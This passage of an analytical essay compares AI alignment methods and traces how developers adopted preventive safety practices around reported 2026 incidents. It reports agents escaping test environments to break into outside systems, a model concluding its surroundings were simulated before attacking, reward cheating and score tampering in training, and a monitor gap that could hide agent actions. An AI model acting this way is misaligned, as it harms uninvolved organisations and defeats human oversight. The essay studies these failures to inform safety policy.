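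They compared seven alignment methods on seven failure modes, which they define as conditions in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. One is an alignment tax that developers won't pay. The other six are:

- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training on something bad, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas (emergent misalignment).
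- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations.

The table counts how many of these six apply to each method.

| Method | How it works | Alignment tax | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People judge answers | Low | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model judges answers by written principles | Low | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Low | 6 |
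| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | Unclear | 5 |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter how a model represents concepts such as honesty | Low | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then trains a stronger one on the results | High | 1 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | High | 0, with 2 unclear |

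RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have five failure modes in common. All three use feedback to adjust a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. Because they fit this standard process, they take little extra work to adopt, but they also share its weaknesses. For example, if a model has learned to hide its real aims before the feedback begins, all three methods may reward the pretence.

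This is a plausible argument about three closely related methods, but it doesn't show that low-tax methods in general fail together. Representation engineering is a counterexample, since it has a low tax and only two failure modes in the comparison, although Dung and Mai elsewhere call its tax moderate. The high-tax methods may also look better than they are, because nobody has used them to train a leading model and their faults have had little chance to appear. For instance, Dung and Mai rate iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in the comparison, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

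Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less commercial pressure, should develop the costly methods. They also propose combining debate with representation engineering, since each compensates for most of the other's weaknesses.

### The case for cheap methods

An alignment method reduces risk only if developers use it, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". Suppose ten developers each pose the same risk. If nine of them use a low-tax method that removes 20 percent of a developer's risk, the total falls by 18 percent. If only one uses a high-tax method that removes 80 percent, the total falls by 8 percent. However, a second low-tax method would add nothing if it removed only risks that the first already removes.

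Tice and colleagues make the same case for alignment pretraining, which shapes a model's behaviour through the text it first learns from. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. For one model, they added invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved well when the stakes were high. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model had to choose between making its successor loyal to the developers' goals and making it loyal to the model's own.

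On the main set of questions, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time and the model with the added documents 9 percent. The gap was about as large (40 and 6 percent) on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After both models were given the usual further training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates on the main set were 34 and 9 percent.

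The ordinary model averaged 49 percent on seven tests of general ability, and the versions trained on the documents averaged 2 to 4 points lower. The researchers call this a minimal tax, but two scores fell by 11 points in the version that used the documents throughout training. A version that added them only in a short final stage lost 2 points on average and behaved almost as well, so a developer could apply the method to a model it had already built.

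These were small models answering two-choice questions, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. Alignment pretraining also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, so it shares at least one weakness with RLHF. It may work better than RLHF against deception, because it happens before a model has formed aims to hide, but the researchers haven't tested this.

Neither Ouyang and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues offer data on how the alignment tax affects adoption. RLHF can't show whether a low tax is enough, because it also improved the product. Alignment pretraining would be a better test because it has a low tax but offers little benefit that users would notice. If most developers adopt it, a low tax may be enough by itself. If they don't, a preventive method probably also needs to improve the product.

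### Alignment or capability?

Researchers disagree about whether RLHF was progress in alignment or mainly a way to make AI more capable. The dispute is partly about definitions. Ouyang and colleagues count a model as aligned if it acts as its users intend, so by their definition a model that follows instructions better is better aligned. They also concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, an argument that someone who cared only about sales could also have made.

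Several of InstructGPT's test scores fell while raters' preference for its output rose, which suggests that RLHF drew out abilities GPT-3 already had rather than simply adding new ones. But a model that follows instructions isn't necessarily safe. When researchers asked for offensive text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's (0.40 compared with 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1). As Laukkonen and colleagues note, preference-based methods aren't tied to any particular set of values.

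According to the shallow alignment hypothesis, some training on human feedback changes what a model refuses to do more readily than it changes the model's underlying knowledge and reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* finds evidence compatible with this in some models, but not enough to conclude that safety training affects only a model's style.

Critics in the AI safety field add that RLHF made chatbots worth paying for, which drew in money and competitors and left less time to prepare for more dangerous systems. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't directly address problems that would arise only with superhuman AI. But they argue that researchers learn which techniques succeed by working on real products, and that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems build on RLHF. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without RLHF, so its net effect on safety is a matter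 of judgement.

Both sides can agree that developers had commercial reasons to adopt RLHF. Its rapid spread is therefore weak evidence that they will adopt methods whose main benefit is a lower chance of a rare, severe failure.

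## Alignment methods against rare failures, before and after the incidents of 2026

RLHF repaid its cost by making chatbots more useful. Four other practices mainly lower the chance of a rare, severe failure, so they are a better test of whether AI developers resist preventive innovations.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, had entered other organisations' systems during tests. People rarely see such visible evidence of the harm that a preventive measure guards against. Comparing what the two companies did before and after gives some idea of how much that evidence matters.

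### Four preventive practices

Developers test for dangerous capabilities by giving a model tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network. If the model does well enough, the developer is supposed to add safeguards before going further. In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed company policies built around such tests, and Anthropic published its first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve such policies.

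These tests measure what a model can do. Testing what it will do is harder, because rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a model does something seriously wrong in 1 of every 10,000 runs, a developer who tests it 1,000 times has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it.

Current models write out their thinking before they act, which lets a second AI system monitor this written reasoning and raise an alarm if the model seems to be planning something it shouldn't. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from several competing developers, urged the industry to keep such monitoring possible. A model penalized in training for incriminating thoughts may learn not to write them down.

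A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was among the first papers to propose them for the most capable AI models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

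Outside evaluators test a model or its safeguards independently of the developer. METR's forerunner tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and Anthropic credits American and British government testers with making its systems more secure. Anthropic proposed a more ambitious version only in September 2026. It would embed evaluators in the company and give them the same access as an employee.

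### How far adoption had got by June 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June, before any of the incidents became public. Seven experts graded each company, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the results in four of the six areas.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Other five |
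|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F to D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | F to D |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D− to D |
| Plans for controlling very powerful AI | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |

The other five are Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and several of its experts are prominent critics of the industry, so the grades may be harsh. But a harsh panel would probably lower every company's grade, which makes the gaps between companies more trustworthy than the grades themselves. Adoption was well advanced at three developers, partial at Meta and slight elsewhere.

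Even the leaders' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. They were also getting weaker in one respect. A promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate gives a dangerous test result a consequence, but Anthropic removed its promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that if a careful company stops alone, it may only let less careful ones take the lead.

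OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such promises, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index's reviewers accused the companies of changing the standards they had set for themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the seven experts, said the companies now planned to release even demonstrably unsafe systems.

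Companies didn't always apply the safeguards they had adopted. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026.

Other preventive work sped up that spring, before anyone outside the companies had seen an agent do harm. Anthropic had found that its models were learning to cheat during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks for rewards. Some tasks rewarded models for exploiting flaws in the scoring, and the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs,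 according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Laws were also coming into force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company would meet Californian and European requirements. It mainly covers models that customers already use, and covers internal models only in some cases. Illinois enacted a law on audits of AI developers on 6 July, before the incidents became public, so the incidents can't have prompted it.

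### The incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computers. An outside tester had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported another case involving an Anthropic model. Anthropic and its testers had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking so they could measure the ability itself.

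The 2026 incidents, though not catastrophic, showed that an agent could leave its test environment and harm someone who had no part in the test. Until then, this had been mostly a theoretical worry.

Even actual harm can go unnoticed unless someone reads the records. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover.

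By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November California sued the company. The state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. No court has yet examined his count, which is of incidents rather than organisations notified.

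### Wider monitoring

OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned RL run on hold, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August. It made a more lasting change to its monitoring, which had previously concentrated on its internal coding agents and most advanced training runs. OpenAI now required monitoring of all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model could use tools. For Astra, a more capable model then awaiting release, the rule covered every use with tools.

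A detector that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity at every step. It passes anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and actions. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert, they are expected to pause the run.

The system needs several stages because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose agents complete a million sessions a day and 10 involve serious misconduct. A detector that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest raises about 1,009 alarms, of which fewer than 1 percent are genuine. Nobody could read a million transcripts, but AI investigators can examine the thousand or so that are flagged and pass the worst to people.

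OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the models being monitored. If it spends $1 billion running models under this system, it spends about another $200 million monitoring them. That is a substantial alignment tax, and customers see no improvement in the product.

Anthropic described similar changes on 31 August. It had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and stopped some riskier RL training for several weeks. Before restarting, it installed a detector that blocks attempts to leave the test environment and alerts a person. It also extended its after-the-fact checks to most other internal use of its advanced agents. Outside testers must now state in every prompt what a model may touch and confirm before each test that the environment has no unintended internet access.

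Anthropic says that its effort to move 150 product engineers to security dates from the spring and that most teams had met their goals by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer as part of the response to the incidents.

The new safeguards soon failed when a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access on 20 September. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. During the halt, it had teams of agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and cut training off from the live internet. It resumed on 1 October.

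Later that month METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, published a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

### Safety cases for training

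On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complications that aviation and nuclear engineers don't face.

The guidelines recommend that developers check training tasks for rewards that encourage cheating, store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend that several senior managers review each safety case, and that any one of them be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.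 If their bonuses depend on those reviews, this would give them an immediate reason to care about prevention.

By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concedes that the new requirements slow down releases.

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering, would probably see this as an improvement on earlier proposals. They complain that most AI safety cases start with a finished model and rest on tests that found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one step. OpenAI's September guidelines start earlier, with training, but leave out deployment, so the company needed its November process to cover the rest.

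They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms what managers have already decided. A veto guards against this only if someone is willing to use it.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls and outside auditors but is not enforceable in court.

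OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and linked them to its commitments under the accord. The arrangements are narrower than Altman promised.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
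| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. They may hold a grudge, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and knew what such access involves.

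Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety group, said that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Both statements appear in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' repost of an NPR report.

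The details of Apollo's terms affect what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may say so.

### Did visible harm speed adoption?

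OpenAI expanded its monitoring more in the month after the Hugging Face break-in than its own account suggests it had before. Agents had escaped during tests, and the company extended its monitoring to tests. This match between the failure and the response is better evidence that the break-in caused the changes than timing alone.

But the agent's escape was only one of OpenAI's two reasons for slowing down in August. The other was early evidence that Astra might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk framework. That evidence would probably have led the company to tighten security even if no agent had escaped. Anthropic's work in the spring also suggests that companies can act without such an escape, since it responded to problems the company had found internally. In November, Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six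 weeks, for reasons unrelated to any incident, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

The incidents probably affected how widely developers applied their safeguards more than whether they had any. Before the incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic says its security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, a gap that came to light only through an accident.

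It is too early to tell whether the effect will last. Demand for flood insurance peaks about a year after a flood and then fades, and these changes were at most four months old in November. By then OpenAI had extended monitoring to most settings where its frontier models are used, so there was no sign that it was cutting back on monitoring. It had also built a control that stops a research run's output within 35 seconds of an order. Because the control is part of the system that runs the models, individual research teams don't have to decide whether to install it. Embedded evaluation is more vulnerable to fading interest because its contracts expire and have to be renewed.

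### Were the methods too immature?

Researchers proposed safety cases for frontier AI only in 2024 and still disagree about how to write them, so a developer had good reason not to have one by July 2026. Testing is older but still unreliable. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and called the subject "unsettled science". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

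Immaturity is a poor explanation for the gaps in monitoring, though, because OpenAI was already monitoring some runs and extended monitoring to many more within weeks. It had not previously decided to pay for monitoring on every run.

Developers might also have doubted that monitoring would work. Some of the institute's reviewers questioned relying on it because "detection is not prevention", and a model could hide its intentions. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised what models wrote in their reasoning during some training runs, which may teach models to hide their intentions.

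In at least one of the summer's incidents, the doubts proved unfounded. According to Casar's letter, an Anthropic model reasoned that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then concluded that they were a simulation. Anthropic could quote this reasoning because it was in the transcript, so a monitor could have raised an alarm. The doubts may still hold in other cases, because investigators find the cases that leave a trace and could miss a model that misbehaved and hid its reasoning.

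False alarms are a more practical worry. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use. People whose smoke alarm goes off whenever they cook may likewise ignore it when there is a fire.

### Competition and harm to outsiders

Developers most often blame competition. Anthropic made its pause depend on its lead over rivals. On 30 November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for industry-wide standards, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026).

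An example shows why a developer might not take a precaution it thinks worthwhile. Two developers each consider a safeguard that costs $5 million. If only one adopts it, it also loses $10 million in sales to the other, which releases its products sooner. Each safeguard reduces each developer's expected losses by $8 million, because an accident at either would bring lawsuits and restrictions on both. The table gives the first developer's gain in millions of dollars.

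| | Rival adopts | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First developer adopts | 11 | −7 |
| First developer doesn't | 18 | 0 |

Each developer gains more by not adopting, whatever its rival does. So neither adopts and both gain nothing, although each would be $11 million better off if both adopted. A rule that binds both would solve the problem, and each would have reason to vote for it.

This is roughly OpenAI's argument. In September, Lehane (2026) set out the company's request for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI also asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

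The November proposal would require developers to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each agreed level of capability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom notes that Pachocki himself thinks the scores are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, and a developer couldn't be sure that its rivals were keeping to a standard that nobody can check.

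Competition can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI stopped training twice without any agreement. One pause lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, so perhaps the company could accept only short delays. Companies also have a reason to blame rivals for their own choices.

The other obstacle is that outsiders bear much of the harm. In the example, suppose each safeguard saves each developer only $2 million, because the victims of an accident can't recover their losses. If both adopt, each saves $4 million and spends $5 million, so they would refuse even a joint agreement, even if the safeguards saved everyone else hundreds of millions. Standards that developers write for themselves can overcome the obstacle of competition, but they will tend to leave out precautions that mainly protect other people.

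Hugging Face didn't agree to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither did most of the organisations that OpenAI later had to notify. If California wins its lawsuit, developers will bear more of the losses they impose on others, so they will have more reason to take precautions. This would help least with the worst cases, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it little more reason to prevent a catastrophe.

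### Alignment as a condition of sale

Some evidence suggests that preventive methods may soon need less help to spread, because customers won't buy agents that misbehave. A chatbot that ignores an instruction produces a bad answer, but an agent with access to a company's files can delete them. Reliable behaviour would then make agents both safer and easier to sell, as following instructions did for models trained with RLHF.

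OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work on a problem for a long time. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests hadn't predicted. With no outside victim or regulator involved, OpenAI withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access.

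In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In November OpenAI cited Astra as a model it was holding back until it met the company's safety standards. Businesses are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its authority, so OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason for the delay. However, it made the decision days after its second containment failure, in the same month that senators and regulators were taking an interest in the first. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have released the model without those failures and the scrutiny.

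Customers can also reward only the improvements they notice. If an agent goes wrong once in 1,000 tasks, a firm that gives it 10,000 tasks a month sees ten failures a month and complains. If the agent does something disastrous once in 10 million tasks, the firm would see one disaster every 83 years on average. A developer whose customers run 100 million tasks a month would face ten such disasters a month, but the firm would still have no reason to pay for preventing them.

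Customers also don't see the conditions in which the summer's incidents happened. Anthropic's models were running with their hacking safeguards turned off, in tests that Anthropic or its partners had set up. Demand for well-behaved products improves the version on sale more than the unfinished or unguarded versions that developers handle themselves.

Everyday and severe misbehaviour may have a common cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The original model and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. If cheating on ordinary tasks leads to more dangerous conduct, a developer who removes the cheating to please customers also makes that conduct less likely.

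The developer ran this experiment itself, with another AI model simulating the outside world. Anthropic also doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment. Still, the experiment showed the link between a common fault and a rare disaster without a disaster having to happen first, much as Kümmell's cultures showed surgeons the bacteria left on their hands.

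## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Hybrid corn, ether and RLHF mainly improved performance. The other nine innovations in the table are wholly or partly preventive. "Delay" means the wait before the benefit or protection begins, and "harm" means what people risk or put up with if they don't adopt the innovation.

| Innovation | Delay | How common the harm is | Visibility of the benefit | Who gains most | Effort | Speed of adoption | What sped it up |
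|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | One season | Lower yields every year | High | The farmer | New seed every year | Nearly all farmers in two Iowa communities in 13 years | Visible yields, promotion |
| Ether | Minutes | Pain in every operation | High | Patient and surgeon | Every operation | Virtually all British and American hospitals in 7 years | Relief that anyone could see |
| Antisepsis | Days to weeks | Infection killed up to half of patients after major operations | Low | The patient | Every operation and dressing | About a generation in Britain and America, less in Germany | Teaching clinics, laboratory tests |
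| Seat belts | None | About 1 death in 3 million trips | Low | The wearer | Every trip | 45 years from the first factory belts to 58% use | Laws on use |
| Smoke alarms | None | About 1 reported fire a year per 330 homes | Low | The household | Once, plus upkeep | From under 25% to 88% of homes in 15 years | Low price, batteries, codes |
| Flood insurance | Little | At least a 1% chance a year in high-risk areas | High after a flood, otherwise none | The owner | Every year | About half of high-risk households after 50 years | Floods, for a while |
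| Deworming pills | Months | Over 90% of pupils infected, most of them lightly | Low | Mostly other people | Every round of treatment | 75% take-up free, 19% for a fee | Free supply |
| Bed nets | None | Common | Moderate | User and neighbours | Every night | 98–99% take-up free, 6% at $3.50 | Free supply |
| HTTPS | None | Unknown | None at first | Mostly visitors | Yearly, until renewal became automatic | Under 30% of page loads after 20 years, nearly all about 6 years later | Free certificates, defaults, labels, rewards |
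| DNSSEC | None | Unknown | None | Mostly visitors | Set-up and upkeep | 4–5% of .com names after about 20 years | Discounts |
| RLHF | None | Poor answers every day | High | Developer and users | Every model | Four large developers within 18 months of InstructGPT | A better product |
| Preventive alignment methods | None | Rare, at an unknown rate | Low | Largely outsiders | Every model or training run | Well advanced at three of nine developers by June 2026 | Incidents, perhaps laws |

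### Which features go with slow adoption

Rogers attributed slow adoption partly to delayed rewards, but these cases are a poor test of that idea because protection usually begins at once. A seat belt works as soon as the driver buckles it, and a bed net works the same night. Hybrid corn spread quickly even though farmers had to wait a whole season for the harvest. The reward for wearing a seat belt seems delayed mostly because crashes are rare, and a driver may not have one for decades, or ever. A childhood vaccine against a cancer of middle age would be a better test.

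Innovations that prevent rarer harms didn't always spread more slowly either. Smoke alarms spread fast even though house fires are rare, and antisepsis spread slowly even though infection after surgery was common.

Visibility fits better, since all three performance-improving innovations had highly visible benefits and spread quickly. But they also rewarded the person who made the decision, so the table can't show which of the two mattered. Among the preventive innovations, visibility predicts little. Smoke alarms did well although it is hard to see that they have saved a house from burning down, while flood insurance did badly even though its cash payouts are easy to see.

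The column on who gains shows why several of the innovations spread slowly. Antisepsis, deworming pills, DNSSEC and HTTPS before 2014 required one person to take trouble mainly for the benefit of others. That doesn't explain the slow spread of seat belts, which protect the person who wears them.

The need for repeated effort helps to explain why seat belts and flood insurance spread slowly, but it can't be the whole explanation. Farmers bought hybrid seed every year, surgeons gave ether at every operation, and developers repeat RLHF for every model, but they soon saw a result each time. A driver who buckles up 10,000 times and never crashes sees no result from the effort.

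Most of the cases in the table therefore fit one rule: adoption was slow if most of the benefit went to other people, or if adopters had to keep making an effort without seeing a reward. Neither condition applies to smoke alarms. Bed nets are harder to explain, because few households would pay $3.50 for one even though they protect their users and are comfortable to sleep under. This is probably partly because households were short of cash. Both conditions apply to preventive alignment methods.

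This rule is weaker than it looks. Five yes-or-no features can form 40 different rules of the type "slow if this or that", so it isn't surprising that one of them roughly fits twelve cases whose outcomes were already known. A fair test would use innovations that nobody had looked at when the rule was written.

### What systematic research adds

Tornatzky and Klein (1982) combined the results of 75 articles on how the characteristics of innovations relate to their adoption. Compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent significant relationships with adoption. Observability was not among them, although low observability is supposed to be one of the main reasons preventive innovations spread slowly. Later work on organisations that adopt information technology also found that compatibility and relative advantage matter. But it found that observability and trialability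 matter too, and it found no link between complexity and adoption. The importance of some attributes probably depends on the adopters and the kind of innovation.

One study that Rogers describes collected most of the data needed to test his claim. Fliegel and Kivlin asked 229 Pennsylvania dairy farmers to rate 33 dairy innovations on 15 attributes, then compared the ratings with how fast each innovation had spread. The innovations that seemed most profitable and least risky to the farmers had spread faster, while complexity, observability and trialability mattered less. Someone could have sorted the innovations into preventive and performance-improving ones and compared how fast each group spread, but Rogers doesn't mention anyone doing so.

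Studies of this kind usually measure an innovation's attributes after people have adopted it, a weakness that Rogers called "postdiction instead of prediction". A farmer who has bought a milking machine and likes it will tend to say that it suited his farm all along. Rogers thought researchers should measure the attributes first and then see how fast the innovation spreads. He cites a 1974 study in which Ostlund collected ratings of new consumer products before they went on sale.

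Other research on behaviour suggests that such after-the-fact correlations can be misleading. In *A Review of Determinants of Behavior and their Efficacy*, Albarracin, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024) reviewed 145 papers, mainly meta-analyses, on the correlates of behaviour and the effects of trying to change it. For general attitudes, the odds ratio (where 1 means no relationship) was 2.58 in correlational studies but only 1.32 in studies that tried to change attitudes. For knowledge, it fell from 2.12 to 1.16. The researchers suggest that people may adjust their stated attitudes to fit what they already do. If the same is true of the perceived attributes of innovations, the strong correlations in diffusion research overstate what a campaigner could achieve by making an innovation look better.

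Few diffusion researchers have directly compared innovations. Rogers classified 6,811 findings in the literature up to 1968, and *Introduction of safety and quality standards for private health care providers*, a case study from Bosnia and Herzegovina, reproduces his results. About 58 percent of the findings were about what kind of person adopts early, and only 1 percent were about why some innovations spread faster than others in the same population.

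Differences in measurement also make the two kinds of innovation hard to compare. Overbye-Thompson, Hamilton and Siew (2025), in *A diffusion of innovations measurement scale*, point out that researchers usually build their questionnaires for a single innovation and measure only some of the attributes. Scores for a smoke alarm in one study therefore can't be compared with scores for a phone in another. Their 19-question scale has blanks for the name of the innovation and the task. They tested it on 2,019 people, with software such as face recognition for unlocking phones as the innovation. The same questions could in principle be used for both preventive and performance-improving products.

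No study appears to have taken a large, unselected sample of innovations, sorted them into preventive and other kinds, and compared how fast they spread. *Disproportionate pace of evidence-based care implementation in pediatric-onset multiple sclerosis* compares two innovations in the care of children with multiple sclerosis, disease-slowing drugs and support for the move to adult care. It argues that the drugs have strong potential for adoption on all five of Rogers's attributes. But the comparison is conceptual rather than measured, and the drugs are themselves partly preventive because they make relapses less frequent.

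### The Finnish solar survey

Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, expected a preventive purpose to make people less willing to adopt solar power. In their Finnish survey they found the opposite, which seems to contradict Rogers.

The survey ran on the website of an electricity company in central Finland from September to November 2021 and asked about two of the company's offers. Customers could rent a panel in a solar park, which took an average of about €1 a month off their bill, or choose a contract for solar electricity, with a basic fee of about €4 a month and a fixed price per unit. Neither required buying equipment. Of 365 people who answered, 284 completed the questionnaire. They rated statements on a five-point scale, including three about solar power's role in reducing emissions and preventing climate change.

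| Factor | Path coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive quality | 0.217 | 0.003 |
| Relative advantage | 0.177 | 0.028 |
| Compatibility | 0.085 | 0.177 |
| Trialability | 0.074 | 0.228 |
| Observability | 0.047 | 0.572 |
| Complexity | 0.035 | 0.615 |

A path coefficient of 0.217 means that if two people differed by one standard deviation in how far they saw solar power as preventive, and were alike on the other factors, their intention to adopt would differ by about 0.22 standard deviations. All the factors together, including age and income, explained about 22 percent of the variation in intentions. The coefficient for the preventive quality is only 0.04 larger than the one for relative advantage, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, although Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen call the preventive quality the greatest contributor.

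The study used a convenience sample of visitors to the company's website. Nobody in it was over 65, although 23 percent of Finns are, and people under 25 made up 24 percent of the sample compared with 11 percent of the population.

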